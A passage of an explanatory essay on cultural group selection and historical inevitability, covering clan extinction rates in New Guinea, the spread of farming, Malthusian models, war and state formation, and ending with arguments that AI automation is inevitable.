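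In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) accepts that larger and better organised groups have displaced smaller ones throughout history, but doubts Boyd and Richerson's account of what happens inside those groups. In experiments with economic games, people tend to copy whoever earns most rather than blindly follow the majority. The top earners are often the most selfish players, so cooperation falls. What people say they value may also differ from what they do. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons, probably because their higher-status neighbours say the same, but they invest more in their daughters. Smith thinks that people often judge and reshape norms to suit themselves, and that these norms often help the group because its members succeed or fail together.

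If Smith is right, intention plays a larger part in the process than it did in Boyd and Richerson's early models, but the overall result may still be one that nobody intended.

### How long selection takes

A little arithmetic shows how small an advantage can be and still transform the world. Suppose that societies with some practice increase in number at a rate of *a* per year, and societies without it at a rate of *b*, after counting the ones that split, collapse or convert. The odds of the practice are the number of societies with it divided by the number without it. After *t* years the top of that fraction has grown by a factor of e^(*at*) and the bottom by e^(*bt*). Writing *s* for the difference *a* − *b*, we get:

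odds after *t* years = starting odds × e^(*st*)

A practice that 1% of societies follow has odds of 1 to 99. At 99%, its odds are 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times as high. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so spreading from 1% to 99% takes about 9.19/*s* years.

| Yearly advantage (*s*) | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,400 years | 4,600 years | 9,200 years |
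| 1% | 240 years | 460 years | 920 years |

With an advantage of 0.1%, someone who lived through the first seventy years would see the practice grow from 1% of societies to about 1.07%. Nobody would notice the change or think there was anything to resist. But the formula leaves out accidents. If there are only a hundred societies, 1% is a single society, and one bad harvest could end the process.

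In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast cultural group selection works. According to Peter Turchin's summary of their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, about 35% of Mae Enga men died of causes related to war, and 18% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Across the peoples in the sample, the rate of disappearance ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that a custom that benefits groups could spread to most of them in 500 to 1,000 years.

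The formula gives a similar answer. A loss of 16.7% of clans per generation is about 0.73% a year. If a custom made clans completely safe from extinction, and surviving clans of both kinds filled the empty land in proportion to their numbers, *s* would be 0.73%. The custom would then spread from 10% of clans to 90% in about 600 years, or from 1% to 99% in about 1,260. No real custom gives complete safety, and one that only halved the risk would take twice as long. At the lowest extinction rate in the sample, even a custom that gave complete safety would take about 14,000 years to spread from 1% to 99%.

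So selection by extinction could have remade the world several times since farming began, but it's too slow to explain a change that took a single lifetime, whereas copying can work much faster.

Turchin thinks that even these figures exaggerate what happened in New Guinea. When a clan lost a war, most of its members usually went to live with relatives in other clans. Those clans spoke the same language and had much the same customs, so only the name of the landholders changed. Even a high death rate among groups produces no selection if the survivors are just like the groups that died. Whole peoples disappeared very slowly, which is why the island still has more than a thousand languages.

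### Determinism at a distance

In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe used selection to defend some versions of technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. He observed that scholars mostly use the phrase to dismiss one another, and he proposed a mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, that would make some of these views respectable. He argued that states and firms compete through war and trade, and that those whose technology and institutions are too weak either copy the stronger ones or fail to survive. People can invent and choose as they like, but only a narrow range of their choices lasts under this competition.

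In eighteenth-century Poland, a single deputy could veto the business of parliament, and the army was tiny beside those of neighbouring states. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country. In 1806 Napoleon destroyed Prussia's army. Prussian ministers then began to free the serfs, opened the officer corps to commoners and later introduced general conscription. Their letters show quarrels, principles and a reluctant king, so the reforms involved a great deal of choice. But a comparison of European states over three centuries shows that those still standing had mostly come to raise taxes and soldiers in similar ways.

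Dafoe argues that both observers can be right because they are looking at different scales. As a rough illustration, suppose that a practice's advantage raises its odds by 1% a year, while accidents push the odds up or down by about 10% a year. The advantage adds up in full, but the accidents partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of time. On a logarithmic scale, the accidents typically amount to 0.5 after 25 years, and the advantage to only 0.25. The two are equal after 100 years, and after 400 years the advantage is 4 and the accidents are typically 2. Comparing many separate societies also makes the advantage easier to see, because accidents partly cancel across societies as they do over time.

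The calculation's weak point is its assumption that accidents leave nothing permanent behind. George Stephenson built his early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because English colliery wagons ran at about that width. Most of the world's railways still use his gauge, since a country that picked another would need different trains at the border. This is path dependence, the lasting influence of an early event after its original causes have gone. Competition may well have made railways unavoidable for a great power in 1870, but it didn't decide the gauge. If constitutions and religions also owe more to early accidents than to competition, Dafoe's theory explains much less of history than its name suggests. He has since applied the argument to what happens inside governments in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), written with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel.

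### Alexander's fish farms

The best-known informal version of this idea is "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), a blog essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. He uses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children, as a name for competition that makes everyone give up what they value. He took the figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each could earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms filter, each earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. The others have the same reason to stop, and if they all do, nobody earns anything.

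The owners are caught in a collective action problem, like the two states that each did better by arming. But the lake would still end up polluted if they never thought about whether to filter. A farm without a filter always earns $300 more than a farm with one, so it has more money to buy up its neighbours. Once more than 700 farms have stopped filtering, those that still filter lose money every month and, by Alchian's rule, disappear.

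Alexander's essay moves freely between these two processes, but they call for different remedies. Owners who understand their situation can ask for a law that makes everyone filter, with inspectors to enforce it. People who copy successful neighbours without knowing what made them successful may see nothing to negotiate about. Alexander does list some things that hold the process back: coordination, spare resources, physical limits on what people can be made to do, and the fact that firms and politicians partly compete by giving people what they want.

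### When selection is weak

Selection between practices requires a lasting difference in how well they succeed, so it weakens when little depends on competing well. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and pollution from fossil fuels costs them money in illness and lost work. People can dispute the example, but a rich country doesn't disappear because its electricity is expensive. Assadi suspects that this freedom to compete poorly may be temporary.

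Fast technical change also hinders selection. Assadi mentions the saying that generals always fight the last war, which would make no sense if wars stayed the same. If a form of army has an advantage of 1% a year under one kind of weaponry, and that weaponry lasts for a century, the army spreads from 1% of states to only 2.7%. If the next century's weapons turn the advantage into an equal disadvantage, its share falls back to 1%. Rapid copying can overcome this, since a practice that gains 10% a year through imitation spreads from 1% of states to 99% in about 92 years. Assadi's point therefore holds best for selection through conquest and collapse, and less well for practices that governments can easily copy from abroad.

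Poor copying can stop a useful practice from taking over even if conditions never change. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* compares how often societies change their customs, as estimated from family trees of languages. For 48 traits in three other language families, the median was about 2.9 changes per 10,000 years, or 0.029% a year. Suppose every such change is a society losing a useful practice. If the practice has an advantage of 0.1% a year, it stops spreading at about 71% of societies, where losses balance gains. With an advantage of 1%, it reaches 97%, and with less than 0.029%, it dies out. The real rates include gains as well as losses, and selection causes some of the changes, so these results show only the order of magnitude.

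Strong defence protects badly run societies from their neighbours. Turchin observes that many small languages survive in mountains such as the Caucasus, while on the open Eurasian steppe one people after another swept across thousands of kilometres. Very few recognised states have disappeared through conquest since 1945. The clearest case is South Vietnam in 1975. Nuclear weapons are probably part of the reason. But if governments have also come to treat conquest as illegitimate, people have deliberately weakened one of the main forces thought to leave them no choice.

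### Limits on action and changes in desire

Competition can make it harmful for people to do what they want without changing what they want. Sweden ended peacetime conscription in 2010, when it seemed to face no threat, and decided to bring it back in 2017, after Russia had annexed Crimea. The policy changed with the outside pressure, although few Swedes had come to want military service in the meantime.

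Competition can also change which values are common. The Shakers, an American sect that practised celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only two or three today. The Amish, who have large families and keep most of their children in the church, grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today. Nobody forced either group to give up its values, but far more people now share those of the Amish than those of the Shakers.

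Assadi similarly distinguishes competition that fixes practices in place from competition that changes what the competitors value. The second kind is harder to undo. If the pressure on Sweden ended for good, Swedes could go back to what they had preferred all along. But once competition has changed people's values, they will follow the new ones even when they are later free to choose.

This complicates the test of whether people would have endorsed an outcome in advance. An early Shaker would presumably have been dismayed by the America of 2026, while a present-day Amish farmer may think that his own community turned out well. The farmer's approval, though sincere, is weak evidence that the process served people, because a process that fills the world with people who like the result would produce approval whatever the result was.

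### Can selection explain anything at all?

Critics complain that a selectionist can explain any outcome once it has happened. Elected governments have become more common over the past two centuries, and a selectionist can say that their soldiers fight better because they believe in the cause. If dictatorships had spread instead, the selectionist could have said that dictators decide faster. If the only evidence that a practice was advantageous is that it survived, it is circular to say that it survived because it was advantageous.

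Alchian's wage example escapes this complaint. He can say in advance which firms will do better when wages rise, and he would be wrong if the average number of workers per machine went up. Historians can rarely make predictions, but they can check each step separately. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* requires evidence that groups differ in some practice, and that the practice spreads between them at different rates. It also distinguishes the ways a practice can spread. A gang of lobstermen may put radio antennas on their boats because they can see them on the next gang's boats. They can't see another gang's bookkeeping, but good bookkeeping might still become common if gangs without it went out of business. These two processes leave different records, so historians can find out which one occurred, if either did.

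Some tests of cultural selection are weaker than they look. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* compares Bantu-speaking societies in Africa with Austronesian ones, most of them on islands in Southeast Asia and the Pacific. In both regions, customs closely tied to the environment changed more slowly than social and political ones. The paper suggests this is because a bad way of getting food harms a people at once, while a clumsy system of inheritance does less immediate harm. The agreement between two such distant regions is impressive, but a selectionist could also have explained the opposite result, by saying that strong selection drives rapid change.

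Turchin's account of New Guinea also warrants caution. He believes that warfare drove the growth of large states, but critics pointed out that New Guinea had constant war and no states. His answer, that war there took place between very similar clans, protects the theory from an apparent counterexample. But it also has implications that he didn't need to answer the critics, such as that flat open country should have fewer languages and larger states. In 2020, Thomas Currie, Turchin and colleagues examined 3,000 years of Afro-Eurasian history and found that large societies did appear more often near the steppe, where they assume that war was most intense. However, distance from the steppe is only a proxy for war, and places near it also differed in trade and horses.

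The looser versions of the theory remain open to the complaint. Smith shows that researchers use "cultural group selection" for at least three processes, which differ in whether people sacrifice their own interests for the group, so a finding that refutes one doesn't necessarily count against the others. In a 2016 comment, Santana and colleagues add that defeated or declining groups usually adopt only some of their rivals' customs. A conquered people may accept the conqueror's god but keep its own festivals, and the conqueror's success doesn't explain why it adopted the god but not the conqueror's festivals.

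Selection is most convincing as an explanation when someone could have identified the advantage beforehand. A well-informed observer in 1500 could have predicted that states with artillery would defeat states without it, but could hardly have predicted whether monarchies or republics would win out. Historians who now explain why so many monarchies fell do so with hindsight.

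## Did anyone choose farming and the state?

Assadi uses the spread of farming as his main historical example of competition leading to an outcome that hardly anyone would have chosen. A field of wheat feeds many more people than the same area of wild land, so an observer 10,000 years ago could have predicted farming's advantage. In his account, farming populations grew, ran short of land and fought the hunter-gatherers around them. The farmers tended to win because there were more of them, and the hunter-gatherers had to leave, take up farming or die. Stone Age people couldn't have agreed to stop this, because they had no way to coordinate across a continent. The geographer Jared Diamond once called farming humanity's worst mistake. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision.

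The adoption of farming is puzzling only if early farmers lived no better than foragers, since otherwise people would have taken it up for its benefits.

### Were the first farmers worse off?

Archaeologists can estimate a person's height from the long bones, and children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review article, researchers since the 1980s have found that height fell and bone disease increased in most places where people took up farming, though in a few places height stayed the same or rose a little. The review attributes the poorer health to famine, a narrower range of nutrients, and infections that spread in permanent settlements. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured 407 adult skeletons from central and southeast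 Europe and found that growth suffered after farming arrived and took about 6,000 years to recover.

Height is a less direct measure of health than it looks, because Europe's farmers were mostly not descended from its earlier foragers. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used more than 500,000 genetic variants to predict the heights of ancient Europeans. Predicted height was high among foragers, dropped sharply when farming arrived, and rose again as farmers mixed with foragers. Some of the drop in skeletal height may therefore come from a change of population rather than from hunger, although such predictions can mislead when they compare distant populations.

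Tooth enamel avoids this problem because it records interruptions in a child's growth regardless of how tall the child would have become. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* reports such interruptions from the period when farming emerged there. But an illness leaves a defect in enamel only if the child survives it, so more defects can mean that more children fell sick or that more sick children recovered. Farming may also have continued trends that were already under way. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* covers 30,000 years in the central Mediterranean, using 361 height estimates and evidence on diet and population. It finds important changes among the first farmers, but also trends that ran for thousands of years before and after them.

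Early farmers were probably less healthy than foragers in many regions, though not in all, and the difference was probably smaller than their height suggests. Their poorer health doesn't mean that farming was a bad way to get food. The economist Samuel Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that people who live close to one another and to their animals may fall ill for that reason alone.

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, therefore compared how much food foraging and farming yielded per hour of work. He collected records of recent foragers, and of farmers who used hand tools and mostly had plenty of land. He counted time in the field as well as time spent husking and grinding, which sometimes took half of a farmer's working hours or more. He also counted the work that went into grain that later rotted in storage or was used as seed.

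| Kilocalories per hour of work | Cultivated cereals | Wild foods | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for risk or delay | 1,041 | 1,662 | 0.63 |
| A foraging family that adds a small plot | 954 | 1,628 | 0.59 |
| A whole group that lives by farming | 951 | 1,628 | 0.58 |

The lower rows account for the months farmers wait for their food. Bowles assumed that an impatient family discounts a harvest by 20% for each year of waiting, while waiting reduces a group's surviving children by only about 2% a year. Farming is also riskier, because a drought can ruin two crops more easily than nine wild species. He estimated that this uncertainty was as bad for farmers as losing 8% of their food, and for foragers as losing 2%.

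The sample of foragers is very small. The difference between the two averages falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level, although it is easily significant in a test based on ranks. Using recent people as a guide to those of 10,000 years ago is also risky, but Bowles makes a good case that most of the errors make farming look better. The farmers in his sample had metal tools, and the foragers had been pushed onto poor land. Modern crops are also far better than early ones. About 76% of a harvest of modern einkorn wheat is edible, against 46% for a wild stand. The main error that makes farming look worse is that some recent farmers were short of land, and Bowles raised all the farming figures by 7.9% to allow for this.

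### Why anyone would start

Bowles can explain why sensible people took up farming even though it yielded less food per hour on average. Suppose a forager gets 2,500 kilocalories an hour from hunting, which fills most of her day, and only 700 from gathering small seeds in the last hour. A garden that yields 1,000 an hour is better than the seeds, so she plants one. But if she replaces her hunting with farming as well, she gets less food for each hour of work, and she also has to clear worse plots further from home. Self-interest explains why she would keep a garden but not why her descendants would do almost nothing but farm.

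She also needs some assurance that she will get the harvest. If anyone in the band may take the ripe grain, as they could take a wild animal she had killed, planting is a waste of effort. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* describes a 2015 study that names property rights, small groups and conservatism, not efficiency, as influences on where farming emerged. So people's rules, which they could argue about and change, probably affected who farmed first.

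Bowles attributes the later spread of farming to competition between groups. Differences in weather, soil and wild food would have made full-time farming worthwhile for a few groups. A mother in a settled village doesn't have to carry small children from camp to camp, so she can raise more of them. Stored grain and livestock are worth stealing, so farmers have a reason to arm, and their larger numbers let them take land from their neighbours. Farming could spread this way even if it made every farmer's life harder.

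### How far farmers replaced foragers in Europe

If farming spread mainly because farmers multiplied, later farmers should descend from earlier farmers, but if it spread because foragers chose to adopt it, farmers in each region should descend from local foragers. Geneticists can now check this in Europe, where the first farmers came from Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, and differed genetically from the local foragers.

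*Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, which added 317 ancient genomes to earlier collections, found a dividing line from the Black Sea to the Baltic. West of it, the arrival of farming brought a large shift from local forager to Anatolian ancestry, which reached the Balkans about 8,700 years ago and Denmark only about 5,900 years ago. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* puts the typical mixture at about 80% farmer and 20% forager ancestry.

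Elsewhere, foragers adopted farming much more often. In the Baltic region they took it up gradually, with little or no genetic input from farmers, according to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*. That study also describes a person who lived in Romania well after farming arrived there and had mostly forager ancestry. Among individuals from early farming periods with detectable local forager ancestry, *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* estimated its share at 9% to 20% in Romania and 9% to 97% in Poland. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports people with no farmer ancestry as late as 4300 BCE, roughly a thousand years after farmers first settled in that part of Poland.

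Local mixing between farmers and hunter-gatherers increased after the farmers first expanded into central Europe. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) found this in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* by comparing simulations of the expansion with DNA from 67 prehistoric people.

Replacement on this scale doesn't require conquest or killing. Suppose 1,000 farmers settle among 1,000 foragers, and the farmers increase by 0.5% a year while the number of foragers stays the same. After about 280 years there are 4,000 farmers. If everyone then intermarries, their descendants have 80% farmer ancestry. DNA alone can't distinguish this kind of slow growth from massacre, or show whether the Baltic foragers took up farming because they wanted to or because their neighbours had left them too little land to hunt on. It does rule out the idea that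 the foragers of western Europe simply saw a better way to live and copied it.

### How population growth absorbed the gains

Farmers later improved their crops and tools enormously, but they may not have lived much better as a result. The English economist Thomas Malthus offered an explanation in 1798. In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbs gains in output, so living standards stay near subsistence.

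Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, turn this into a short model. Output per worker depends on the technology *A*, the land *X* and the number of workers *L*:

income per worker = (*AX*/*L*)^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger where land matters more to the harvest. When more workers share the same land, each gets less. Adults spend a fixed share of their income on children, so they raise more children when their income rises.

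Suppose land and labour matter equally (α = ½) and a village has 100 workers who each earn 1 unit. The model gives every child a single parent, and at that income each adult raises one child to adulthood, so the population is stable. Then someone invents a plough that is as good as having twice the land.

| | Workers | Income per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 100 | 1.00 |
| When it arrives | 100 | 1.41 |
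| One generation later | 141 | 1.19 |
| Two generations later | 168 | 1.09 |
| Three generations later | 183 | 1.04 |
| Five generations later | 196 | 1.01 |

The villagers who first use the plough are 41% richer than people were before it. Five generations later, their descendants are only 1% richer than people were before the plough, and the population has almost doubled. In the long run, income settles at the cost of raising a child divided by the share of income that people spend on children, a formula that doesn't include technology.

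But even in this model, people could permanently raise their living standards by choosing to spend less on children. If they spent a fifth less of their income on children, incomes would settle 25% higher. The village would also end up with 36% fewer people, however, which would be a serious handicap if a larger village wanted its land. People who preferred small families could therefore be better off and still lose out to people who preferred large ones.

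Real populations adjust through deaths as well as births. In the equations that *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* gives for such economies, a fall in real wages lowers the birth rate and raises the death rate. Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014), in *The Invisible Cliff*, modelled a farming population that settles new land. It may have surplus food for a long time, and for longer if it has more land or better yields. Then shortages quickly raise deaths and lower births, and living conditions stay poor indefinitely. People who took up farming on empty land may therefore have chosen well for themselves and their grandchildren. Later generations would have been worse off, but too numerous to go back to foraging. The long surplus could also help explain why some early farmers weren't shorter.

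To test Malthus's theory, Ashraf and Galor needed a measure of technology that didn't depend on population, since crowded societies may also invent more. They used the number of years since most people in a country had taken up farming, because an earlier start was associated with more advanced writing, metalwork and transport later. Across 147 countries, those with a 1% longer history of farming tended to have populations about 1.09% denser in 1500.

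Something else might have caused both the early farming and the dense population. So Ashraf and Galor also looked at how many wild plants and animals suitable for domestication each region had in prehistory. This affected when people began to farm but should not have influenced the population of 1500 in any other way. For the 96 countries with such data, the estimated effect was 2.08%, considerably larger than in the simple comparison.

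Income estimates were available for only 31 countries. In those countries, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% more people per square kilometre but only 0.16% more income per person, which is not distinguishable from zero. Similarly, 1% more productive land went with 0.58% more people per square kilometre but only 0.04% more income per person. By 1500, better technology had increased the world's population but, as far as anyone can tell, had hardly raised income per person.

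With so few countries, the real effect on income could be as high as about 0.4%. The income figures are reconstructions by the economic historian Angus Maddison, and if he had filled gaps by assuming that everyone was about equally poor before industrialization, the test would be circular. Maddison denied doing this. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with more frequent data, the estimate for 1500 barely changed, though a similar one for the year 1000 became weakly significant, at 0.12%. National averages also don't show how much of each harvest the people who grew it kept.

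### War and the growth of states

In much of the farming world, a ruler took a share of the harvest. The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that, at least in Europe, rulers grew more powerful because of the demands of war. A king who wants to hold off his rivals needs money to pay soldiers. To raise it, he needs officials who know what people own and some way to force those who refuse to pay. He still has the officials after the war, so he is better placed to fight the next one. In 1975 Tilly wrote, "War made the state, and the state made war." In a later essay he compared rulers to racketeers, who charge for protection against dangers that they partly create.

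Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that the rulers of the surviving states had rarely planned the kind of state they built. They wanted to win wars, and treasuries and ministries developed as they pursued that aim. The Dutch could borrow from rich merchants and hire soldiers, while the tsars, who had less money to draw on, bound peasants to landlords and landlords to military service.

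Tilly's account fits Latin America badly. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that governments there paid for their nineteenth-century wars with loans and customs duties, which left them with debts instead of strong administrations. A ruler who can borrow abroad has less need to find out what his subjects own. So war seems to build states only when rulers have to pay for it at home and have enough control to collect the money.

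In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared war with rival explanations of social complexity. Their sample, from the Seshat database of past societies, covers 373 societies in 35 regions across the world between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. They measured complexity by a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was, for example whether it had full-time judges. For each century, they tested which of 17 variables predicted complexity a century later, given how complex the society already was.

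The variables stood for competing theories. One was that people needed a state to run irrigation, roads and markets. Others were that elites built one to protect their wealth from those below them, or that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing allowed strangers to cooperate. After trying more than 100,000 combinations of variables, Turchin and colleagues found consistent support only for agriculture and war. Societies grew more complex where farming was older and more productive, where people had a greater variety of weapons and armour, and above all where iron and cavalry had arrived. In their equation for size, the arrival of iron and cavalry together roughly doubles a society's expected size within a century, and the effect keeps growing after that. Models that combined farming with public works or markets fitted the data much worse.

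Farming alone was not enough to produce a large state. Turchin and colleagues also looked at 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE. In 23% of them, no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres (about the size of Iceland) appeared before 1500. Where one did appear, it most often took about 2,000 years.

A variable can predict growth without causing it. For example, large states might have developed better weapons, rather than better weapons producing large states. *Rise of the war machines*, an earlier Seshat study, provides evidence against this explanation. It found that military technology advanced with world population, connections between regions, ironworking and horse riding, while a state's size and government made little difference. Stateless herders on the steppe north of the Black Sea were the first to fight on horseback.

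A more serious problem is that iron and cavalry are a poor measure of war. Iron also made better farm tools, as Turchin and colleagues acknowledge. Both innovations also spread across Eurasia within the same few centuries, so the dozens of societies they affected may provide little more evidence than a single case. Cases in which weapons arrived suddenly from outside are therefore useful. The Hawaiian islands had at least four chiefdoms when James Cook's expedition reached them in 1778. Soon after Western arms became available, the chief Kamehameha used them to unite the islands. He wanted to do so, which makes him a good example of a person steering history. But several other chiefs wanted power too, and guns made it likely that some chief would end up ruling all the islands.

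### How far to trust the Seshat data

Seshat's researchers turn the judgements of historians and archaeologists into codes that record, for example, whether a society had professional soldiers. In 2019 Whitehouse, Turchin and others used these codes in *Nature* to argue that moralising gods appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the analysis had treated missing evidence about such gods as evidence that people didn't believe in them. Most of the gaps were in societies that left no writing, and the conclusion depended on how researchers filled them. The journal published a retraction in 2021. The historian Edward Slingerland and others had also complained that research assistants chose many of the codes and that specialists had not properly checked them.

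In the 2022 study, Turchin and colleagues handled gaps by running the analysis many times with different plausible values. This method is better, but it can't correct a code that is wrong. Other researchers' agreement offers limited reassurance, because they mostly use the same data. *The two types of society* applied a different statistical method to Seshat and largely reproduced earlier findings, but it would have done so even if the codes were mistaken. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which rely on Seshat. To check the codes, independent teams would need to code the same societies again from the original literature.

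### People who refused

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that people in the past discussed how to live, and often decided against farming or against rulers. They stress how slowly people took up farming. Bowles cites evidence that people can domesticate a wild cereal in fewer than ten generations, yet domesticating rice in China took as long as 5,000 years. People who sowed a little grain on a flood plain each year and spent the rest of their time fishing were apparently in no hurry to become farmers.

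Graeber and Wengrow point out that people in Britain had largely stopped growing cereals by about 3300 BCE and returned to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept their cattle and pigs. Their descendants built Stonehenge. Native Californians knew of peoples to the east who grew maize, but most did not grow it themselves.

Their argument about hierarchy is more speculative. Around 300 CE the people of Teotihuacan, a city of perhaps 100,000 in central Mexico, stopped building great pyramids and began building comfortable stone apartments for most residents. Graeber and Wengrow think the people had overthrown their rulers. They may be right, but no written account of the change survives, and a secure ruling group might also have chosen to build housing. Archaeologists can't conclude that there was no king just because they find no palace. The 2019 Seshat article failed because it drew much the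 same kind of conclusion from missing evidence.

In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James Scott describes the highlands of Southeast Asia as a refuge for people fleeing the rice-growing kingdoms in the valleys, which wanted taxpayers, labourers and slaves. He argues that many hill peoples chose their way of life to stay out of reach. They moved often, lived in small groups without strong chiefs, and planted roots such as cassava, which a tax collector can't easily find or carry away. The historian Victor Lieberman objected that there is little direct evidence for flight on this scale, and that hill peoples had other reasons to live as they did. The customs that Scott explains as ways to avoid the state may simply suit steep hillsides.

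Scott's later book *Against the Grain* (2017) explains why early states depended on cereals. Grain ripens above ground at a known time, so an official can measure it, take a share and store it. Turchin and colleagues tested this idea too, and found that growing grain instead of root crops did not help predict complexity. But the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali reported in 2022 that societies that relied on cereals were more hierarchical, and that how productive their land was mattered little. The two studies use different samples and measures, so the question is still open.

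### Did refusal change the long-run result?

The essay *The Ride of Our Lives* compares humanity to children on an amusement-park ride with an ornamental steering wheel. It argues that anything which gives a short-term competitive advantage will come to dominate, whatever people think of it. Over ten thousand years, farming and the state fit this description rather well. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* notes that farming villages developed independently in about a dozen regions after the last Ice Age. Even if each of twelve regions had been as likely to reject farming as to adopt it, the chance of all twelve rejecting it would be 1 in 4,096. The regions shared an improving climate, so their odds were not fully independent, but farmers from a single region that adopted farming could spread to the others.

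Retreats from hierarchy were also common. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* finds that societies often lost size and complexity but gained them more often. When people left a failing state, a neighbouring one was usually still growing.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, show that a people could refuse war for centuries and then be conquered in a few weeks. Their Polynesian ancestors had farmed and fought wars, but the islands were too cold for their crops, so the Moriori lived by fishing and gathering. They also adopted a law against killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori, who farmed and had recently acquired guns, arrived by ship. Some of the younger Moriori men wanted to fight, but a council decided to keep the law. The Māori killed or enslaved them. Of about 1,700 Moriori, about 100 were still alive in 1862.

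Refusing to submit to a state sometimes made a great difference to which state people ended up with. The Tlaxcalans of central Mexico governed themselves through a council and held out against the Aztec empire for generations. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, they fought him, debated whether to join him, and then supplied thousands of the soldiers who destroyed the Aztec capital in 1521. Without them, his few hundred Spaniards would probably have failed, at least that time. Mexico would still have had a state, but with different rulers and perhaps, for a long time, a different religion.

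For many generations, people in the hills of Southeast Asia succeeded in refusing state rule, and those who lived and died there untaxed got what they wanted. Scott dates the end of this refuge to about 1950, when roads, telephones and aircraft began to bring the hills within reach of lowland governments.

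## Are technologies inevitable, or can societies refuse them?

The hill peoples of Southeast Asia didn't invent the roads and aircraft that ended their refuge, and mostly didn't want the officials who followed. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity as a whole has little more say over technology than the hill peoples had. They expect people to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can slow but can't stop from reaching the valley floor.

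They offer three kinds of evidence. Inventors often make the same invention independently at about the same time. Civilisations that had no contact developed similar technologies. Governments have failed to hold back technologies that offered large, quick advantages. They conclude that AI able to do entire jobs is coming, and that the only real choice is whether to speed it up or wait for somebody else to build it.

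Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In a reply called *Technocalvinism*, Drago, who co-founded another start-up, says that Mechanize needs engineers to believe automation is inevitable so that they will come and help. He adds that people who truly thought an outcome was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. This second argument is weak, because someone can believe that a railway is bound to come and still want to own it or have it sooner. But if Mechanize can bring automation sooner, Barnett and colleagues can't treat its timing as beyond anyone's influence, and other people can presumably delay it.

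### Inventors who had the same idea

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the process that industry still uses to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the US patent office. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter, who calls such near-simultaneous inventions common. He notes that the companies behind Bell and Gray spent millions of dollars on the dispute before Bell's side won in 1879.

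In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person, in an article called "Are Inventions Inevitable?" At least six men claimed to have put electric motors on railways. Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas's conclusion: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

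In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are working on the problem. He noted that people, including Engels, had repeatedly arrived at this idea independently. He also held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries that more than one person makes independently, so a discovery made only once needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, whose unpublished discoveries other scientists later made again.

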